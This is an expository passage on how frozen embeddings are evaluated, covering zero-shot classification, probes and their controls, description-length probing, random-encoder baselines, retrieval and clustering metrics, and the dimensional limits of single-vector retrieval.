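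Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples. It requires an image encoder and a text encoder that share an embedding space, as CLIP's do because they were trained on images paired with text. The evaluator writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and embeds it. The predicted class is the one whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

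The CLIP paper points out that comparing an image embedding with an embedded phrase for each class is also linear classification. Each class score is a weighted sum of the image embedding's coordinates. The weights are the coordinates of the embedded phrase, so the text encoder supplies the weights that a probe would have to learn from examples.

On average over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched a probe trained on the same image embeddings with four examples per class. Zero-shot CLIP is given the name of each class, such as "dog", while the probe has to infer what a label refers to from examples, and a photograph of a dog on a sofa doesn't show which of the two is meant. But on two datasets, one of flowers and one of satellite images, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a probe trained on one example per class. On another, the researchers estimated that a probe would need 184 examples per class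 to match zero-shot CLIP.

A wrong zero-shot answer may come from the label's name. ImageNet has one class for the crane that lifts loads and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone can't distinguish them. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but a text encoder without that context could embed the word as a type of athlete. Adding "a photo of a" before each label raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points. The image embeddings didn't change, so these gains came from better descriptions of the classes.

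Zero-shot and probe scores can also rank encoders differently. In Xiao and colleagues' results, E5-V averaged 74.5 with linear probes, ahead of the commercial model Voyage-multimodal-3 at 71.3. In zero-shot classification, on mostly the same tasks, E5-V averaged 50.0 and Voyage 58.2. E5-V's image embeddings seem to contain the distinctions between classes but to match the class names less well.

Zero-shot classification is perhaps the classification task least tied to a fixed taxonomy, since anyone can define new categories by typing their names. But an image encoder such as DINOv2 must first be linked to a text encoder, and the task can only test distinctions that someone can put into words.

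### Accessible information

It is tempting to read a probe's score as the amount of information in the embedding, but information theory makes this reading awkward. The mutual information between an input X and a label Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality says that for any function φ,

I(φ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A frozen encoder is such a function, so this generalizes the earlier point that processing a sentence can't add information about it. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore consider mutual information a poor way to choose between encoders.

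*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* draws a different conclusion from the same mathematics, that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can, despite the common advice to keep probes simple. Any probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

A precise definition of how easily a readout can extract information comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle, it contains everything about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader who can't break it learns nothing. They therefore measure information relative to a limited family of readouts, V. The usable information that X gives about Y is

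I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any readout in V can achieve with X as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The loss for one item is −log p, where p is the probability the readout assigns to the correct label.

We can calculate this for the six animals if we treat them as the whole population. Without the embedding, the best prediction for each question is fifty-fifty, which gives a loss of 1 bit per animal. Here V contains every readout that draws one straight line and assigns a fixed probability to each side. For flight and for night activity, a line separates the groups completely, so the loss falls to zero and the usable information is 1 bit. For mammal or bird, one of the best lines puts the swallow and the ostrich on one side and the other four animals, three of them mammals, on the other. The readout assigns "mammal" a probability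 of 0 on the first side and 3/4 on the second. The average loss is 0.54 bits, which leaves 0.46 bits of usable information.

A readout that memorized all six vectors would reach 1 bit on every question, which equals the mutual information. The vectors contain all the information about zoology, but a linear readout can recover less than half of it.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message makes its contents available to an ordinary reader, and a good encoder does something similar for a linear probe. A high probe score therefore means that the encoder has put the distinction into a form that linear probes can use. The probe also learns from its training labels, so researchers use control tasks and untrained encoders to estimate how much of the score is due to the embedding.

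The definition doesn't specify which family of readouts to use. Linear readouts make sense if users will attach linear classifiers to the embedding, but for a search engine that ranks by cosine similarity, the relevant readout is the ranking.

### Counting the labels a readout needs

The size of the training set also limits the readout. Jastrzebski and colleagues argue that if an embedding loses no information, a powerful enough readout with enough labelled data could do equally well without the embedding. An embedding is valuable because it lets the readout learn from fewer examples. They therefore recommend reporting scores for several training set sizes.

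Whitney and colleagues showed how much this can matter with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared the raw pixels with two learned representations. One came from a network trained to classify small colour photographs, and the other from a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder, trained on the digits themselves. The table gives the probe's average loss on new digits, where lower is better:

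| Labelled digits | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder was the best of the three with 60 labels and the worst with 31,936, when even the raw pixels did better. It had probably discarded details that the probe could have used once it had enough examples. But none of the three did well with 60 labels. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to giving the correct digit a probability of about 50%.

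Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss and counting how many labels the probe needs to reach it, instead of fixing the amount of data. To reach a loss of 0.1, the probe needed 3,395 labels with the photograph network and 31,936 with raw pixels. With the autoencoder, it did not reach that loss on the available data. With only 60 labels, the autoencoder would have come out best in an ordinary comparison, whereas this method shows that there isn't enough data to decide.

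Reversals this large may be unusual. When Jastrzebski and colleagues used all of their training data instead of 30%, word embeddings moved by about 0.6 places in the ranking on average, and the order averaged over many tasks hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues also found that the ranking of image encoders generally stayed the same when the number of examples per class changed. The amount of data seems to matter most when choosing an encoder for one particular task.

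The best measure still depends on the situation. Whitney and colleagues accept that if someone will never get more labels than they have, ordinary accuracy with that number of labels may be the right basis for choosing an embedding. Their own method requires someone to set a target loss, and its results also depend on the type of probe and how it is trained.

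## How much of a probe's score is owed to the embedding?

A probe could label 97% of words correctly as nouns, verbs and so on even if the embeddings don't encode grammar. It may have learned from its training labels that "dog" is nearly always a noun, in which case the embedding supplied only the identity of the word, which is already in the text. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule this out, because the same common words appear in the training and test sentences.

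Researchers devised the main checks for this problem in 2019 and 2020. The methods are still in use, but the original results are out of date because newer encoders have long since surpassed the ones tested.

### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tested ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes an embedding for each word in context. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

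The control task assigns a random tag to every word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition and "the" as a plural noun. Each word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, in both training and test sentences. A new probe of the same design then trains on these random tags.

These tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. It can only guess the tags of words that didn't appear in training. If 5% of the test words were new and one guess in ten was right, the best score to expect would be 95% + 0.5%, or 95.5%.

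Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. The table compares this with two small neural networks:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

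The large network had the highest accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but it also learned 92.8% of the arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the embeddings organize words by grammar. The linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags and much less able to memorize. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but the large network's selectivity with dropout was still only 4.1.

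The control score shows only how well a probe could do by memorizing. A linear probe that can memorize 71% of random tags may not have relied on memorizing when it learned the real ones, so selectivity is not the number of points owed to the embedding.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between embeddings. Hewitt and Liang applied the same linear probe to both of ELMo's contextual layers and to an untrained network with random weights, which took ELMo's trained word vectors as input:

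| Embedding | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On real tags, probes on ELMo's second layer score barely higher than probes on the untrained network. But the results on random tags show that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on that layer therefore rely more on grammatical information that ELMo acquired in training.

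Hewitt and Liang's method relies on their claim that only the probe can learn a control task, but in this comparison the control score ranged from 65.2% to 75.7% with the same kind of probe. The embedding clearly contributes to the score by making words easier or harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions their claim. Its probe, which uses prompts to a language model, reached 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

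The control labels also have to preserve any shortcut that a probe could use to score well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which copies an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels.

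All 50 of the main probes beat their controls. The average margin in AUROC was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, instead of comparing two accuracies. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she needs to send him the labels.

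If both have the same trained probe, a label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 99% costs almost nothing, one with 50% costs 1 bit, and one with 1% costs 6.6 bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe. The online code gets around this by having both of them train one as the labels arrive:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its training procedure and the random starting values.
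2. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any predictions. With K classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train a probe on that block. They use the same data and settings, so they get the same probe.
4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has every label.

If the first block has t₁ labels and there are S blocks, the total is

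L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their embeddings)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1% of the data and then roughly doubled the amount sent at each step.

An invented example has 800 labels from two classes. With embedding A, the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 labels. With embedding B, that probability starts at 0.6, rises to 0.75 and reaches 0.9 only after 400 labels.

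| Labels sent | Bits with A | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 15 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 30 | 83 |
| 401–800 | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 206 | 318 |

The final probes are equally good, but A has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples. The online code thus combines into one number the probe's performance at different training set sizes, which Whitney and colleagues studied by varying the number of labels.

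Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. A complicated probe then makes the message longer, and training removes units that add more bits than they save. The two codes gave similar results.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that had two hidden layers. These are the accuracies and online code lengths, in thousands of bits:

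| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. These vectors ignore context, so "love" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb. No probe can always get its real tag right, but its random tag never changes. The two tasks still had different code lengths, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the random tags. In the variational version, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

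On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the real tags in only two of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed alone could also reverse the accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers.

Description length still depends on assumptions about probes. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that a code which includes the weights requires a prior, which determines in advance which weights take few bits to send. An evaluator could choose a prior that favours a particular probe. The online code needs no such prior, but its length depends on the agreed probe and training procedure.

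### Encoders with random weights

An evaluator can test whether the encoder's training produced the useful structure by running the same probe on an untrained encoder. A short code or high selectivity doesn't show that training produced it.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, did this for sentence embeddings. They started with trained word vectors of 300 numbers each and combined them into sentence embeddings of 4,096 numbers in three ways, all with random weights. They trained only the probe on the task. The simplest method multiplied every word vector by the same random matrix and pooled the results, for example by keeping the highest value of each coordinate. The other two used recurrent networks, which process words in order.

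They compared these with two trained encoders on ten tasks from SentEval, a standard collection at the time. InferSent had learned from sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. SkipThought had spent about a month learning to predict neighbouring sentences. These are the accuracies on four of the tasks, with the best of the three random encoders for each:

| Task | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
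|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable or hostile film review | 78.1% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| Favourable or hostile product review | 80.0% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Type of question | 88.8% | 90.8% | 88.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 83.1% | 84.1% | 79.5% |

Over all ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points behind InferSent and 0.4 ahead of SkipThought.

Training still matters, because the random encoders used trained word vectors. The result shows that most of the performance came from those vectors and little from learning how to combine them. Wieting and Kiela note that SkipThought used older word vectors, which put it at a disadvantage. Taking the best of three random encoders for each task also slightly inflates their scores.

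The number of coordinates also affected the score. Pooling the original 300-number vectors gave 81.5% on question types, and the random matrix alone raised this to 88.8%. As with the six animals, classes are easier to separate with more coordinates. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size.

The small gaps also reflect the tasks, many of which depend mainly on which words occur. In another test, Wieting and Kiela had the probe detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The random matrix, which ignores word order, scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing. The best random network scored 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%. InferSent scored 57.3%, barely more than the 55.2% of a random network with nearly the same design, so its training helped very little on this task.

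*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a linear probe can extract it, and "emergent" only if pre-training put it into the network's weights. As evidence of emergence, the paper requires, among other things, that the probe score higher on the pre-trained network than on a randomly initialized network of the same design.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a formal statistical test of the same kind. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responses" with the standard analysis. In the paper's similar example, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with some success from the embeddings of a randomly initialized BERT, a 2018 language model. Comparing probing results with those from randomized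 networks made some findings disappear and others much weaker.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

The same check has caused trouble for a newer way of finding meaning in vectors. A sparse autoencoder is an autoencoder whose middle layer is many times larger than its input, but in which only a few units are active at once. It rebuilds each vector x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where each d is a learned direction, each z is the activity of one unit, and most of the z values are zero. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to a recognizable concept.

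Researchers use automated interpretability scores because they have far too many units to inspect by hand. A language model is given passages that activate a unit and writes an explanation of what they have in common. A model then uses the explanation to make predictions about new examples, such as whether the marked words in a passage activated the unit. The score is high when these predictions are correct.

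Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of Pythia, a family of transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They did the same with copies whose weights they had replaced with random values. The automated interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was clearer in the smallest.

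As a further control, they replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise when running the trained model, so no word had the same vector twice. The scores fell to about chance. The metric does detect something, but a random network that keeps words distinct is often enough to score well.

One unit in a randomized network shows how this can happen. The automatic explanation described it as responding to adjectives of size, but the active word in all three listed examples was "small". A unit that responds to one word is easy to explain, and the explanation can make it sound more general than it is. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomized ones. Training had produced more abstract units, but the average interpretability score didn't reflect them. Heap and colleagues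 don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from randomized ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by keeping the language model trained and holding parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when probes could use only a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the units were used to edit facts in the model.

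### Should a probe be weak or strong?

The control-task approach favours probes that can't memorize much. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a weak probe underestimates how much information the embedding contains. The paper calls the choice between "the embedding encodes grammar" and "the probe has learned the task" a false dichotomy, because a probe can extract only information that its input contains.

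Hewitt and Liang's own results suggest that a weak probe can miss information in an embedding. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The network's selectivity was only 1.9, but its extra accuracy suggests that the embeddings contain syntactic information that the bilinear probe missed.

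The paper also challenges the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing, since people have to memorize words too. It proposes a different control, which keeps the real labels and removes the context from the embeddings. The gain is how much less uncertainty about the tag remains with the full embedding than with the control. For English, uncertainty about the tag started at 3.61 bits per word. A strong probe reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, and to 0.23 bits with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits.

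BERT came out ahead in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. According to the theory, fastText's lead can't come from extra information, because a BERT embedding determines which word it belongs to and so contains everything that the word's fastText vector does. The probe failed to extract that information with the available data.

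This result supports the main reply to the objection, that what matters is how accessible the information is. Embeddings that lose nothing all contain the same information as the text, so a perfect probe couldn't help anyone choose between them. The paper concedes that good embeddings may make information easier to extract and calls for a precise definition of "easier". Usable information, described earlier, is one such definition.

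Choosing the simplest probe doesn't work either. Pimentel and colleagues found that very simple probes favoured one-hot codes over BERT. A one-hot code has one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word it represents and 0 everywhere else. It contains nothing about grammar, but it makes the word easy to identify, which is most of what a simple probe needs for tasks like part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues recommend plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity and using harder tasks. BERT's advantage was much larger when the probe had to work out the full grammatical structure of a sentence.

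Recent papers mostly treat the two sides as answering different questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says that a linear probe tests whether information is linearly decodable, and that its failure doesn't show the information is absent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) defends linear probes on the grounds that a transformer's components read its internal vectors largely through linear maps, so information has to be linearly accessible to affect the model's next action. The researchers also tried a neural network probe with two hidden layers. Both probes got worse in the same way as the model needed more steps of inference to work out its opponent's type, so the decline wasn't just a limit of the linear probe.

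Changing the strength of the probe doesn't help when two properties are correlated. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy, perhaps by recognizing individual words. It proposes an "encoding probe", which is used to reconstruct the embedding from properties of the input. An evaluator can include both word identity and grammatical category among those properties and measure how much the category adds to the reconstruction.

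## How do retrieval, clustering and similarity tasks test an embedding?

Retrieval, clustering and similarity tasks use the distances between frozen embeddings directly, so they test which kinds of likeness dominate the embedding space. They don't train a probe, so the results can't be due to something a probe memorized.

### Ranking by distance

In a retrieval test, the evaluator embeds a set of queries and a stored collection, ranks the stored items by their closeness to each query, and compares the ranking with judgments of which items are relevant. These judgments come from people or from a rule. Römer and Dickscheid, for example, tested video encoders by using each test clip as a query and ranking the other clips by cosine similarity. They counted a clip as relevant if it had the same action label as the query.

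Suppose the query is the bat and the collection is the other five animals. By Euclidean distance, the ranking is owl, swallow, hedgehog, dog, ostrich. Three common measures turn a ranking like this into a score:

- **Recall at k** is the share of all the relevant items that appear among the first k results.
- **Average precision** is the average of several shares, one for each relevant item. Each is the proportion of relevant results from the top of the ranking down to that item.
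- **nDCG** (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives a relevant item at position i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1). The score is the total credit divided by the highest total that any ordering could reach. If the judgments have grades, more relevant items earn more credit.

If "relevant" means "active at night", the relevant animals are the owl, in first place, and the hedgehog, in third. Recall at 2 is 1/2. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, and nDCG is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63), or 0.92. Other definitions of relevance give very different scores for the same ranking:

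| Relevant means | Relevant animals | Recall at 2 | Average precision | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | Owl, swallow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Active at night | Owl, hedgehog | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Mammal | Hedgehog, dog | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Random orderings would have a mean average precision of 0.59, so for mammals this ranking is worse than chance. The score also depends on the distance measure. Cosine similarity puts the ostrich second and the swallow fourth, which lowers the average precision for "flies" to 0.75.

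The cutoff k can also decide whether a result looks good or bad. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tests whether encoders for program code can find code that works. The best encoder ranked a correct solution first for only 33% of the 939 queries, but placed one in the top ten for every query. It would therefore do very well when another program checks all ten candidates, but poorly when someone copies the first result. Römer and Dickscheid chose average precision partly because it needs no cutoff. They also considered the top result alone unreliable, since it can be a near-duplicate of the query.

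### Searching across media

In cross-modal retrieval, the query and the stored items are different kinds of data, such as a typed description and a set of sound recordings. The encoders must share an embedding space, as in zero-shot classification.

Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, trained encoders for sound, video and text. On AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds, their model ranked the right recording first for 45.8% of captions, compared with 35.4% for the best earlier model. On a speech retrieval test, it scored 85.6, while the other models scored close to zero.

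The other models' audio embeddings may still contain information about the words people spoke. Cross-modal retrieval also requires the vector for a recording to lie near the vector for the matching text. Vyas and colleagues trained for this by replacing some captions with transcripts.

An embedding's score depends on which pairs of media it was trained to match. Vyas and colleagues point out that ImageBind, which links every other medium to images, does poorly at matching sound with text. LanguageBind, which links everything to text, is weaker at matching sound with video.

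Cross-modal retrieval can reward distinctions that a list of categories leaves out, because a description can mention anything. In *Self-Supervised Visual Representations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Patel, Gomez and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 1.8 million captioned Wikipedia images to predict the topics of each image's caption and article. Its features matched images with text better than those of a network trained on ImageNet's labels. The networks are long out of date, but the result fits their argument that a fixed set of visual classes may not cover the richer meanings in such image-text collections. But retrieval only requires a description to be closer to its own item than to the others, so an embedding can leave out any detail that isn't needed to tell the items apart.

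### Clusters

A clustering task tests whether the embeddings form groups that match the labels when the clustering algorithm doesn't have the labels. The usual score for text embeddings is V-measure, which combines two quantities. Homogeneity, h, is high when each cluster contains items of only one class. Completeness, c, is high when all the items of a class are in the same cluster. With C for the class, K for the cluster and H for uncertainty in bits,

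h = 1 − H(C | K)/H(C)

c = 1 − H(K | C)/H(K)

V = 2hc/(h + c)

By the k-means criterion, the best division of the six animals into two clusters puts the bat, the owl and the swallow in one and the hedgehog, the dog and the ostrich in the other. These clusters match flight exactly, so V-measure is 1 for flight. For night activity, each cluster has two animals of one class and one of the other, so V-measure is only 0.08. It is also 0.08 for the split between mammals and birds, for the same reason. Yet a simple threshold separates the night animals perfectly, and the bat query had an average precision of 0.83 for them.

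V-measure also depends on the number of clusters. Putting each of the six animals in its own cluster groups nothing together, yet for all three questions it gives perfect homogeneity, a completeness of 0.39 and a V-measure of 0.56. Evaluators therefore need to use the same number of clusters for every encoder they compare, usually the number of classes.

### Similarity ratings

In a similarity task, people rate how alike the two items in each pair are, and the evaluator computes the similarity of the two embeddings. The score is a correlation between the ratings and the computed similarities, usually Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only their order. With no ties, it is

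ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's positions in the two orderings.

Suppose two people rank the five animals by similarity to the bat. The first thinks of habits and ranks them owl, hedgehog, swallow, dog, ostrich. The second thinks of anatomy and ranks them hedgehog, dog, owl, swallow, ostrich. The toy embedding's order has a correlation of 0.9 with the first ranking and 0.2 with the second. Averaging the two rankings would hide the disagreement between the two people.

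Similarity ratings were once the standard way to compare word and sentence embeddings. *Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) argues that these ratings make a poor gold standard, partly because the instructions leave "similar" too vague. In one dataset, raters gave "stock" and "oil" 6.34 out of 10 but "stock" and "egg" only 1.81, apparently because they thought of the stock market rather than a shop's supplies.

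Scores on rated sentence pairs were also a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Wang, Kuo and Li compared six sentence embeddings, including several based on BERT. One BERT version came last on a standard set of rated pairs, with a correlation of 0.20, but first on two tests of classifying film reviews. Another used whitening, which transforms the vectors so that they spread more evenly in all directions. It came first on the rated pairs, with a correlation of 0.72, but fifth on one of the film-review tests, where it scored 80.2% against the first version's 87.0%. Its rank on similarity also depended on the measure used. In a comparison of five BERT-based models, it fell from third with cosine similarity to last with Euclidean distance.

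The EvalRank paper reports that whitening mostly improved the order of pairs that weren't very similar, which it suggests matters little in practice. EvalRank instead keeps only the quarter of pairs rated most similar. It mixes them with thousands of other words or sentences, takes one member of each pair as a query and checks how high the other ranks. One of its scores is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the other member's position.

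Across word-embedding models, EvalRank scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with accuracy at classifying film reviews, compared with 0.82 for the best of nine sets of word-similarity ratings. But on a test of inference between sentences, one set of ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy, while EvalRank reached 0.61. EvalRank seems to be an improvement for many purposes, though it still takes its correct answers from the ratings that Wang, Kuo and Li criticize.

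### The same vectors in a larger collection

A retrieval score depends on both the embedding and the collection being searched. Removing the owl and the swallow from the toy collection raises the bat's average precision for mammals from 0.42 to 1.00, although no vector changes. Adding a nightjar, a bird that flies at night, next to the bat in the original collection would lower the score from 0.42 to about 0.33.

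In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) saw the effect with real text. When they added a million web passages to SciFact, a test collection of about 5,000 scientific documents, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20%, even though the queries and their correct answers stayed the same. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that growing collections harm dense embeddings more than sparse vectors, which have many more coordinates, most of them zero.

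S and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call goodness:

G = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ₋

G is the difference between the average similarity scores of relevant and irrelevant documents (μ₊ − μ₋), divided by the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores (σ₋). The irrelevant scores were found to roughly follow a bell curve, so if G is 3, about one irrelevant document in 740 outscores a typical relevant one. A collection of 46 documents will usually have none that do, but a collection of 50,000 will have about 67, enough to push the right answer out of the top ten.

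### Which sets of items can one query return?

Benchmarks test only a tiny share of what people might search for. QUEST, a retrieval test with 325,000 documents, has 3,357 queries with about 20 correct documents each, but there are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these sets an embedding can return at all.

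A single dimension is too few. On the toy night-activity scale, the ostrich is at 0.1, the swallow at 0.2 and the dog at 0.3. No query on this scale can have the ostrich and the dog as its two nearest animals, because the swallow lies between them. Adding the flight dimension makes such a query easy, because it moves the swallow far from the other two.

The general argument starts from a collection of n documents in which someone might want any k together. There are C(n, k) such sets, the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each set needs a query vector that scores its documents above all the others. All vectors have length one. Weller and colleagues require the lowest score inside the set to exceed the highest outside it by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the ranking.

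Now take two different sets, S and T. Some document is only in S, and another is only in T. The query for S must score the document from S at least 2γ above the one from T, and the query for T must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes in d dimensions gives

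C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

or, after taking logarithms,

d ≥ log C(n, k)/log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, an embedding must have at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any two documents out of a million, and at least 52 to return any ten. To return any 1,000, it must have at least 3,296, not far below the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings that Weller and colleagues tested.

These are only minimums, so the researchers also tested how many dimensions are enough in practice. They left out text and encoders. Every document and query had its own vector, and an optimizer adjusted these vectors directly to fit the correct answers for all possible pairs of documents. They added documents until the optimizer failed, which happened at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 36 with 10, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. They then fitted a curve to these results and extended it far beyond the tested range, to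 4,096 dimensions, where it predicts failure at about 250 million documents.

### A simple test that strong encoders fail

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a dataset in plain English. Each of its 50,000 documents names a person and lists fewer than 50 things the person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, and exactly two documents are correct. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

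The table gives recall as a percentage. The first three systems use one vector per document, with between 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions:

| System | 46 documents, recall at 2 | 50,000 documents, recall at 2 | 50,000 documents, recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embed | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
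| BM25 | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, is a common lexical baseline, meaning a comparison system based only on which words occur. It scores a document by which query words appear in it, giving rare words more weight. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a separate vector for each word or piece of a word. It finds the most similar document vector for each query vector and adds up these similarities. The word "quokkas" in a query then has to match only one part of a document, while a single-vector model has to blend the document's nearly 50 unrelated likes into one vector.

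LIMIT scores had no obvious relation to scores on BEIR, a widely used set of retrieval tests. Of the six single-vector encoders tested on both, Qwen3 Embed had the highest BEIR score but nearly the lowest recall at 100 on LIMIT.

BM25 is at the top of the table because the queries and documents use the same words, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking by understanding. Weller and colleagues made another version of the small dataset in which they replaced the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Every system's score fell, but BM25's fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. BM25 ended up below most of the single-vector encoders, which could still match many of the synonyms.

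The documents aren't hard to understand either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. It could compare the text of each query directly with the text of each document, whereas the encoders had to compress each text into one vector first. This suggests that the single-vector format, or the way people train encoders to use it, causes much of the failure.

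### Is the number of dimensions to blame?

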